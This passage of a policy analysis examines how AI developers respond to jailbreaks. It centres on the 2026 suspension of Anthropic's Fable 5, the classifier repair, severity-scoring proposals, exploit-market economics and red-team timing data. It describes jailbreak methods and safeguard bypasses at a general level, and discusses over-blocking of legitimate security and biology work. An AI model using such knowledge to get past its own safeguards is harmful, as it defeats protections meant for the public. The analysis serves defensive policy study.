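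Barton-Cooper and Gleave's answer is incomplete too, because a quick filter doesn't remove the need to retrain. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) argues that most models learn from a fixed set of known attacks and then stay the same after release, which leaves them open to new ones. It proposes a continuing cycle in which one model searches for new attacks and another trains against them, much as OpenAI does with Atlas.

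Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers. He and Barton-Cooper complain that these companies set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't promise to act on any particular finding. They want an independent body to publish how long each developer takes to fix reported jailbreaks. These figures would be most useful if they gave separate times for the first working filter and the retrained model. With a single "time to fix", a company that never retrains could look faster than one that counts a jailbreak as fixed only when the retrained model is ready.

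## What happened when the US government demanded a fix for Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline three days after launching it, because reports of a jailbreak had led the US government to restrict the model. It came back more than 18 days later with a stricter filter. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and whether Anthropic had refused to fix it. Most of the figures on the repair come from Anthropic.

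### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On the same day it gave a small group of cyberdefenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, was testing Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way past the cybersecurity safeguards and promptly told Anthropic (Herrera and Nolan, *The week that changed AI*, 2026).

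On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. They suggested he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy did so that day and said he was also worried about other companies' models. At least five more companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

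On Friday 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. When it didn't, the Commerce Department imposed export controls in a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, even inside the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone's access to both models, while its other models kept running.

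Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday, but by Tuesday the talks had deadlocked. Fortune (2026) reported that the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and that Lutnick wrote of "significant progress". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5, the less guarded model, came back first, presumably because Anthropic and the government could choose who used it.

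### Did Anthropic refuse to fix it?

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on 13 June. He wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks also accuses the company of putting its consumer model ahead of safety in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Another official called the controls a last resort after hours of begging, according to a summary of a Politico report by the privacy association IAPP.

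People close to Anthropic dispute the administration's account. They told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that the first call gave no details, only a demand to remove the model within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The accounts also differ on timing. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to get the model withdrawn, while an Anthropic source said the 90-minute demand came at 1 p.m.

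Anthropic and the government also disagree about the launch. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company had earlier made the weaker claim that officials knew of the plan and didn't object. An administration official complained that Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. That is true, but Anthropic had said publicly at launch that a jailbreak could happen.

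Ninety minutes was too short to build and release a filter. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, staff needed at least that long just to create and evaluate a classifier. Withdrawing the model was therefore the only practical way to meet a demand to fix or withdraw it in that time. Anthropic could still have paused the model while it worked on a filter. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order.

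But a quick filter might not have satisfied some officials, who wanted more than a fix. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei realised the letter would force the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that another official said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been pushing for emergency export controls before the launch.

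### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It says the demonstration Anthropic saw identified a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known. The company's 30 June notice adds that in one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

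Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested, including its small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had elicited only routine defensive work.

Officials described a much worse problem, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the stronger model's full cyber abilities. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition.

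Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking what any defender would ask. Anthropic had chosen her as a reviewer and given her the report, but other security experts also wrote to the administration that leading models from other companies had the same issue.

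Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but it doesn't show what else the technique could have obtained. To find out, someone would have to test the technique on problems that only a model as strong as Mythos can solve. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but didn't describe the results.

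This may be why the two sides were arguing about different things. An administration official said that other companies' models weren't national security threats because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards was worrying because of the capabilities a larger one would expose. There was some reason to expect larger gaps. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's report on the model, the UK AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

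### What the repair changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report over 99% of the time. Anthropic says the answer in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. This is hard to avoid when the jailbreak looks like ordinary programming. Sangfor could teach its filter to tell harmful role-play from harmless role-play because the two involved different requests. But an attacker who has copied someone's code may ask for a review and fixes in exactly the same words as the code's owner.

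Anthropic may also have stopped the jailbreak partly by blocking cybersecurity tasks more broadly, not just the one technique. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the company said in a post on X that its new classifiers would block more of these tasks.

Technical work probably took only part of the 18 days. According to a US official, Anthropic arrived in Washington wanting to show that it had already resolved the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, said the changes weren't good enough, so Anthropic made more. Agency heads then approved them one by one. Anthropic hasn't said when its first new classifier was ready, so we can't tell from this case how fast a developer can build one under pressure.

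Officials at first insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, according to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite. No developer could have met that demand. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains that in the same month Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The eventual fix met a standard that testers can check, because it concerns one known technique.

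### The safety margin

Anthropic's classifiers block many requests that the company knows are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a safety margin, and it gave Fable 5 a wider one than any earlier model.

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories:

- Prohibited use, such as ransomware or sabotage of a power plant.
- High-risk dual use, which includes penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) and writing exploits. Professionals do this work every day, but so do criminals.
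- Low-risk dual use, such as finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find.
- Benign use, such as debugging or installing patches.

The classifiers are supposed to block everything in the first two categories. The safety margin covers much of the third and, by mistake, some of the fourth.

An example with invented numbers shows how the margin protects against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores the danger of each request from 0 to 100. Prohibited requests score at least 80, high-risk ones score 60 to 79, and the rest score less than 60. If the classifier always scored correctly, blocking everything from 60 upwards would be enough. Now suppose somebody finds a jailbreak that lowers any score by 25 points. A prohibited request that scored 80 now scores 55 and gets through.

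If the developer instead blocks everything that scores 40 or higher, the same request still scores too high to pass. The jailbreak now helps only with requests that originally scored below 65, nearly all of which are in the safety margin. However, every user with a harmless request that scores between 40 and 60 gets a weaker model, even when nobody is attacking.

Anthropic says that Amazon's technique, like the other jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, reached only this margin. If that is right, the safeguards worked as designed, and the June repair directly prevented little harm because the answers it made harder to obtain were never very dangerous. Its main benefit would then be that the government allowed the model to return.

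### Loosening the filters again

Anthropic cut back on false positives over the next two months. The table lists its published figures for each stage.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Anthropic's figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Launch with a wide safety margin | Safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | Blocks the reported technique over 99% of the time |
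| 7 August | More precise biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology requests sent to a weaker model |
| September | New cybersecurity safeguards with Fable 5.1 | 60% fewer false positives |

The first figure is an average over all users, so it is a poor guide to how often the safeguards interrupt people who work in security. If 2% of sessions concerned security and the safeguards interrupted half of those, they would add only one percentage point to the average. One practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief US reports that common terms in defensive work triggered the safeguards far more often than the 5% figure had led them to expect. That figure is the share of sessions in which the safeguards trigger, including those where they should, but the practitioner treats it as the false positive rate.

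The June repair concerned cybersecurity, and the later biology improvement didn't reverse it. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked because refining the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. In August, Anthropic began letting Fable 5 answer everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork, but still sent questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model.

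Anthropic has also described the 85% figure in two ways. In August, it said the figure was the fall in all biology requests sent to a weaker model across its products. In September, it applied the figure only to harmless medical and elementary biology questions. A researcher who works on viruses could have seen almost no change under either description.

The 60% fall in the cybersecurity figure reflects both greater precision and a change in the rules. Anthropic attributes it partly to its decision to let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. Users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could also expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from these safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models as saying that such interruptions were one reason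 his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

Within three months of the order, Anthropic allowed a more capable model to do most of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get. Anthropic would still block their one exploit demonstration. The change fits Anthropic's view that the finding was minor, though Anthropic itself decided what to allow.

Anthropic hasn't said how much the June classifier increased false positives, but its later figures give a rough upper limit. It reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer cybersecurity false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. If the 60% fall is measured from the level after the June repair, that level was less than 2.5 times the launch level, because a 60% fall from anything higher would leave Fable 5.1 above the launch level. Fable 5.1's safeguards still trigger more often than those of Opus 5, a less restricted Anthropic model.

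Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the official's statement that CAISI had rejected the first changes, because safeguards can be better than anyone else's and still not be good enough for a model this capable. Resilient Cyber also says CAISI verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's notice doesn't include that claim.

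FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives a more independent comparison. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get four leading models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. By late July, the safeguards on Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood the attacks, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each failed for less than $300. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after the repair, so we can't tell from its result whether the original safeguards would have done as well.

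### A severity scale for the next jailbreak

During the suspension, the two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

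An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the results:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The score is lower if many of the model's answers are wrong and only an expert could tell which.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works for. A jailbreak that exposes a single vulnerability scores zero.
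- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models somebody needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. One that is already public gets the full score.

A jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, regardless of the other axes. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two of Anthropic's examples. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while getting the model to repeat a database attack from common tutorials is CJS-0.

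Capability gain depends on the date, which is why the hypothetical Log4Shell jailbreak would have been serious in 2021 but rates CJS-0 today. If open models stay six to seven months behind the best closed ones, as Barry estimated, a new jailbreak that unlocks something only the leading model can do might also drop to CJS-0 in about half a year, because attackers could then get the same help from a model with no safeguards. A repair that took that long would make little difference.

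The total score sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if the scores seem too low for the danger. They can do this, for example, when no quick mitigation exists because the jailbreak exploits something fundamental that will take a long time to patch. A jailbreak that a filter can't stop could therefore get a higher rating than an otherwise identical one that a filter can stop. This makes sense because total harm depends on how long the jailbreak keeps working as well as on the harm it does each day. The rule also means a developer can't use the difficulty of retraining as a reason to treat a jailbreak as less urgent.

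As Anthropic describes it, Amazon's technique would probably be rated CJS-0, since every model tested could do the same. Officials would have rated it much higher. A shared scale wouldn't have ended that disagreement, but it would have focused both sides on what the jailbroken model could do that other models couldn't, which they could test.

### Who should assign the score?

CNAS proposed a different scale on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Three of its four axes closely match Anthropic's.

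| Question | Anthropic's axis | CNAS's axis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How dangerous is what the attacker gets? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work for? | Breadth | Universality |
| How many people could obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| How much work does an attack still take? | Ease of weaponisation | No separate axis |
| Does it work in long conversations and agent tasks? | No separate axis | Depth |

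Depth is a useful addition because a jailbreak that keeps an agent working on an attack for hours is more dangerous than one that produces a single prohibited answer. CNAS also considers whether a jailbreak works across unrelated fields, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, while Anthropic's draft covers only cybersecurity.

The larger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to do the scoring. They would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak and its variants, test them on models from across the industry, and decide when to publish. The response would range from a patch, through broader changes to the safeguards and identity checks, to cutting off public access. If officials had followed this procedure in June, they would have compared Fable 5 with other models before restricting it. Instead, Anthropic published its detailed comparison more than two weeks after the restriction.

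Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, objects that a scale run by AI developers will have the same credibility problem as when software makers score their own flaws. The developer would score capability gain, which is the most important judgement because a zero ends the assessment. The rule against lowering a total doesn't prevent the developer from giving a low score at the start.

The newsletter would prefer an independent body such as OWASP to run the scale. OWASP is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities, a project the newsletter's author helped found. The newsletter also warns against relying on severity alone. US government agencies used to set deadlines for fixing software flaws by their scores on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which doesn't account for whether attackers are using a flaw. They now use a method that does. A jailbreak's danger also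 depends on the setting, since a customer-service chatbot can do far less damage than an agent that controls a company's servers.

Government scoring wouldn't be neutral either. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, though Sacks denied that this influenced the order. The NSA, one of the two agencies CNAS would put in charge, had reportedly wanted controls before there was a jailbreak to assess. An independent body would have less at stake, but it would need access to the models and to reports that companies might not want to share.

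In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, put forward a newer proposal, a CVSS-style rating that grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026). This reduces the risk that each company will use a different scale, but the proposal still comes from the developers, so it doesn't resolve the objection about self-grading.

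Anthropic says it is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, including a new programme for outside researchers. It promises to start deploying preliminary defences against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that somebody is using to cripple power grids or banks, as soon as it confirms their severity. Its notice gives no timetable for less severe jailbreaks.

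The company will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks, share the safeguards it builds in response for officials to test, and provide early access to major new models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick made this cooperation a condition of lifting the controls and said he could reimpose them. Anthropic must therefore report jailbreaks of its own models to a government that has already taken its models offline because of one. Without an agreed severity scale, the company has a reason to describe each finding as minor.

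### Withdrawal and the missing test of retraining

Anthropic withdrew both models within five hours of receiving the letter. Unlike a filter against one technique, this stopped every jailbreak of them, including any unreported ones.

By Anthropic's count, the decision affected a product available to hundreds of millions of people. They could still use Opus 4.8, so they lost only the advantages Fable 5 had over it. But attackers could use Opus 4.8 too, and it could do everything in Amazon's report. Withdrawing a model is worthwhile only if it prevents more harm than the value people lose by not being able to use it. By Anthropic's account of the jailbreak, the withdrawal prevented almost no harm, while by the officials' account it could have prevented a lot, because Fable 5 might have turned out to have abilities that no other public model had.

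The order also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it to find and fix flaws. Their access already came with looser safeguards, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 let them do little they couldn't already do.

Anthropic could have responded more narrowly by sending every request that looked related to cybersecurity to Opus 4.8 for a few days, much as it was already doing with biology. This filter would have caught many harmless requests from programmers, but people using Fable 5 to write reports or study history would hardly have noticed. A crude filter like this is quicker to build than one that has to avoid harmless requests.

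The effects also spread beyond Anthropic. OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, and some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off access a "kill switch". Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the policy volatile and argues that it undermines global efforts on AI safety. A developer that voluntarily paused a model for a few days would probably cause less alarm, so these effects were partly due to how the government acted.

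The case can't be used to compare a filter with retraining. The fix Anthropic described was a new classifier, and the company reported no change to the main model's weights. Fable 5.1 has new weights, but Anthropic released it with new classifiers and looser rules, so its results don't show how much the weights contributed. A fair test would run Amazon's technique against both models with the classifiers switched off.

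Retraining would also have been an awkward way to fix this jailbreak. Anthropic wants its models to find and fix flaws in code, and training a model to refuse such requests might make it a worse programmer for everyone, including the vetted defenders who use the same weights through Mythos 5. A filter can apply to only some users, and it is easier to undo. Anthropic loosened the biology filter on Fable 5 in August without releasing a new model. If it had trained Fable 5 to refuse to look for vulnerabilities, it might have had to reverse that training before it could allow the same work in September.

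## What do the prices of exploits and jailbreaks say about the supply of new attacks?

A fix is worth more if attackers can't easily replace the attack it blocks. Suppose a jailbreak does $10,000 of harm a day, and attackers start looking for another only when it stops working. If they need 30 hours to find an equally good one, the fix prevents $12,500 of harm. If they need a year, it prevents $3.65 million. Security researchers have argued since the early 2000s about which case better describes software. Their evidence includes how often different people find the same flaw and what buyers pay for secret exploits. For jailbreaks, the most useful evidence so far is how long skilled testers take to find one.

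### Does fixing flaws use them up?

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, argued that looking for flaws might do more harm than good. He imagined a researcher who finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher reports it, the vendor releases a patch, the flaw becomes public, and attackers use it against everyone who is slow to install the patch. Call this harm C_pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless a criminal finds the same flaw, which has probability p. The criminal then uses it secretly, doing harm C_priv, until somebody notices and the flaw becomes public anyway. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected harm only if

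p(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

For example, if secret use does a quarter as much harm as public use, p has to be more than 80%.

To estimate p, Rescorla looked at how quickly people found flaws in Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. If they were using up a limited stock, they should have found fewer as each program aged. He found no significant decline in any of the four. The pooled flaws from all the programs in his data did show a decline, but he thought this overstated the true rate because the data covered too few years. Even at face value, the pooled decline meant that half of the flaws would still be undiscovered after roughly two and a half to three and a half years.

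The benefit of reporting flaws looked doubtful even if criminals would eventually find every one, because reporting brings the harm forward. If people treat harm a year from now as 3% less important than harm today, reporting is worthwhile only when secret use of a flaw would do at least 12% as much harm as public use. Rescorla thought secret use was unlikely to do that much harm, because attacks tend to reveal the flaw.

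Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, repeated the test with better data. Rescorla's database didn't reliably record which version of a program had introduced a flaw, so they traced 140 flaws through the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritized security. Most of the flaws (62%) were already there when the seven-and-a-half-year study period began. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. By one statistical model's estimate, people had found about two-thirds of the older flaws by the end of the period.

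So people were slowly finding OpenBSD's remaining flaws, taking at least 2.6 years to find half of the older ones. Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, had estimated a faster decline from a smaller dataset. Reports may also have fallen partly because fewer people were looking for flaws, which neither study could measure.

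Later work supports the slow decline. Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox data in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* They found that both programs became more secure with age, although new code wasn't necessarily safer than old code. Bommarito (2026) found in *The Scrutiny Gradient* that flaws in 22 basic Linux components had existed for a median of 4.7 years before being fixed.

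Rescorla's argument against reporting is much weaker for a hosted model. The argument depends on the harm that follows publication, but the developer of a hosted model can fix a jailbreak for every user at once without publishing it. C_pub is then close to zero, so reporting reduces harm even if p is small, although the developer still has to pay for the fix. Rescorla acknowledges that the balance could change for flaws that a vendor can fix without disclosing them. A jailbreak that also works on other companies' models is a partial exception, because news of it could lead to attacks on those models.

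Slow depletion is a bigger problem for model developers than for OpenBSD, which kept at least 61% of its code unchanged throughout Ozment and Schechter's study. Each retraining changes a model's weights, and Fable 5.1 came out twelve weeks after Fable 5. If half of a model's weaknesses took two and a half years to find, people would find about 6% of them in twelve weeks. AI tools should speed up the search, as they did when Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws in one release. Some of the work also carries over, because a developer can use its collection of known attacks to train the filters for the next model.

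Rescorla excluded research into new classes of flaw from his criticism. When somebody discovers a new kind of programming error, people may quickly find many examples and then run out of easy ones. Jailbreaks could follow the same pattern. Attackers can reword a prompt in endless ways, but those prompts may rely on a much smaller number of techniques. If so, fixes that cover a whole class of attack would deplete the supply of new jailbreaks faster than fixes for single prompts.

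### How often do two people find the same flaw?

The number of flaws in a program also affects how often separate searchers find the same one. Suppose you secretly know of some flaws in a program, and over a year other people find 100 flaws in it, including 5% of yours. If all flaws are equally easy to find, those 100 are about 5% of the total, so the program has about 2,000. If the others find 20% of yours, it has about 500.

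*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the research institute RAND, drew on rare access to real secret exploits from 2002 to 2016, held by a group it calls BUSBY. The exploits used zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that the vendor hasn't yet released a fix for. They had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years after the flaw was discovered. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile.

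Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found more overlap in flaws reported to vendors. They counted a rediscovery only when two different parties had reported the same flaw. The first version gave higher figures, which The Hill reported as 15% to 20% within a year (*Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*). The researchers then discovered that many apparent duplicates in Chrome's database came from Google's automatic testing or from one person reporting twice. The table uses their corrected figures.

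| Study | Flaws examined | Found again by somebody else |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ablon and Bogart | 207 secret exploits held by one group | 5.7% in a typical year |
| Herr and colleagues | More than 2,600 reported flaws | 12.7% overall, from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android |
| Atefi and colleagues | Reported flaws in Chromium and Firefox | 4.3% to 12.4%, depending on the browser and type of release |

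The last row comes from *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, by Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues. Chromium is the open-source project behind Google Chrome.

The figures measure different things. People who report flaws often use similar tools on the same new code, while BUSBY's researchers may have looked for flaws that others would miss. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries happened within a month of the first disclosure. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software, went unnoticed for years until two teams found it within days of each other.

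The RAND figures also have critics. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the dataset is small and may be unusual, and that public disclosure is a poor measure of how often hostile governments find the same flaws in secret. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, an exploit seller named Brown puts the average shelf life closer to one year. That estimate may conflict less with RAND's than it seems to, because exploits BUSBY had bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

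Ablon and Bogart suggest that the overlap may be low either because flaws are so plentiful that searchers rarely find the same one, or because flaws are very hard to find. In either case, fixing a flaw that no attacker knows about brings little benefit. Fixing a flaw that attackers are already using could stop them for years if flaws are hard to find, but if flaws are plentiful, the attackers will soon have another.

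Atefi and colleagues offer some evidence that fixing flaws makes the rest harder to find. In Chromium, the rediscovery rate was only twice as high in the finished browser as in the development versions, even though about six and a half times as many outsiders reported flaws in the finished browser. Those flaws also stayed unpatched for much longer, which gave people more time to rediscover them.

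Researchers also found that outside bug hunters report different kinds of flaws from those that attackers exploit. Jailbreak bounties could have the same weakness. If a developer pays only for universal jailbreaks that answer a fixed set of questions about biological weapons, it may learn little about the narrow jailbreaks that criminals use for fraud or hacking.

### How buyers set the price of an exploit

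People who find a flaw can sell it either to the vendor, through a bug bounty, or to an exploit broker. Brokers typically resell exploits to government agencies or private organisations without telling the vendor. Herr and colleagues note that malicious buyers are almost always willing to pay more than the vendor.

Brokers kept their prices private until 2015, when one called Zerodium publicly offered $1 million for an exploit against iOS, the iPhone's operating system. Within a year it had halved the offer, according to Fortune (2016). The table lists some top offers since then. A zero-click exploit works without the victim doing anything, and a full chain combines several exploits to take over a device.

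| Year | Buyer | Top offer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | Zerodium | $1 million for iOS |
| 2016 | Zerodium | $500,000 for iOS |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2.5 million for zero-click Android, $2 million for iOS |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million for a full chain on Android or iOS |
| 2024 | Crowdfense | $9 million for a zero-click full chain sent by text message |
| 2025 | Apple's own bounty | $2 million, or more than double that with bonuses |

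The 2019 Zerodium prices come from Security Affairs, and the Crowdfense offers from SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits*. Schneier (2025), in *Apple's Bug Bounty Program*, quotes Apple describing its reward as the largest of any bounty programme that it knows of. But Crowdfense had offered $5 million to $7 million for iOS exploits the year before, according to SC Magazine. Crowdfense also offered up to $3.5 million for exploits of Apple's Safari browser and $3 million for Chrome. Its smallest rewards were $10,000. A researcher might still choose Apple, because the sale is public and the company will fix the flaw.

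Labour explains only a small part of these prices. BUSBY took a median of 22 days to turn a usable flaw into a working exploit, which comes to $44,000 if an expert costs $2,000 a day. That figure leaves out the time spent finding the flaw and the searches that found nothing, but Ablon and Bogart still conclude that most of the price reflects how much buyers want the exploit and how few are for sale. They add that the buyer often decides the price regardless of how long the work took (passage reproduced in blkstone, 2017, *RAND Zero Days Thousands of Nights*). One firm told them that its prices were three to five times those on Zerodium's list.

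### What a rising price proves

A higher price sometimes reflects better security. When Zerodium began paying more for Android exploits than for iOS ones in 2019, it said that Google and Samsung had made full exploit chains very hard and slow to develop.

But the price can also rise because more buyers want the exploit. SecurityWeek reported that Operation Zero, a Russian broker, had raised its offers for Android and iOS exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million, citing high demand. Neither system had become a hundred times harder to attack. A falling price is ambiguous too, because a broker with enough iOS exploits will offer less for the next one even if iPhones are as secure as before.

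Published offers are maximum prices for the best exploits, so they don't show what anybody paid. A completed sale is more informative, because it suggests that the exploit cost the seller less to produce than the price. If a large, well-known offer goes unclaimed for a long time, the exploit is probably either very expensive to find or worth more elsewhere. Ozment and Schechter discuss an earlier proposal by Schechter for an open market in flaws, where prices would approximate the labour cost of finding one. They note that the organisations buying flaws at the time kept their prices secret.

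The Crowdfense list also predates AI models that can write exploits for a few thousand dollars. The cheap exploits that Anthropic and Epoch AI measured used flaws that the vendor had already fixed, so they don't compete directly with zero-days. But if AI also makes unknown flaws easier to find, prices could fall even as vendors fix more flaws than ever.

Buyers also pay more for exploits they expect to last longer. Suppose an attack is worth $10,000 a day to its user. It is worth about $5.1 million if it lasts 1.4 years, but only $100,000 if the developer blocks it after ten days. Fast fixes can therefore discourage attackers even when the supply of new attacks is unlimited, because some attacks will no longer be worth the cost of finding them. This is a reason to add a filter quickly even if another jailbreak will eventually get past it.

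### Is there a market for jailbreaks?

Jailbreaks should usually sell for much less than phone exploits because buyers have good substitutes. A government that wants to read one person's messages needs an exploit for that person's phone, but somebody who wants help writing malware can use any model that is good enough, including an open one with its refusals removed. Open models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a jailbreak of a closed model is worth only what the closed model's extra capability is worth to the attacker. The jailbreak can also stop working at any time.

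Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that many jailbreakers publish their findings on X instead of accepting a developer's secrecy terms. A jailbreak that anyone can copy has no market price, but it may do more harm than an expensive one that only a few people know.

The evidence on illicit sales is thin. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from Anthropic that a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market if there were no legitimate, well-paid way to report it, but they give no example of such a sale. They do report that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, and that the terrorist group Boko Haram reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking so that they can get help with weapons and plan attacks. These cases show demand for jailbreaks, but a group that trains its own members may not need to buy them.

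### How long skilled testers need

The time experts need to break a model is a better measure of its security than a price, because it doesn't depend on how many buyers there are. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies (2025) of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. But the institute's testers still broke every system they tried.

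Jailbreaking a model to get help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers had evidently put most of their effort into the most dangerous subjects. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. General ability explained only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and Davies attributes the improvement to developers' work on safeguards. So developers can't expect a smarter model to be safer unless they also invest in protecting it.

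At $200 an hour, seven hours of expert work costs $1,400, less than a thousandth of Apple's top reward. The true cost is higher because the seven hours cover only the time the institute's experts spent on one model, after they had already developed their skills and tools. An ordinary criminal would probably take much longer, or fail. But even a cost of $14,000, ten times as high, would be less than a hundredth of Apple's top reward.

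Results from 2026 show how quickly the effort needed to find a jailbreak can fall. In January, Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent about 1,700 hours attacking its newest classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak. In February, the UK institute announced a stronger automated attack. CNAS reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April, and later broke Fable 5's safeguards for single exchanges within hours. These tests involved different attackers and mostly different models, so the new attack doesn't account for the whole difference, but CNAS credits it with making jailbreaks easier to find in general. One new technique can undo months of progress, just as the discovery of a new class of programming error can expose flaws in old software that people thought they had fixed.

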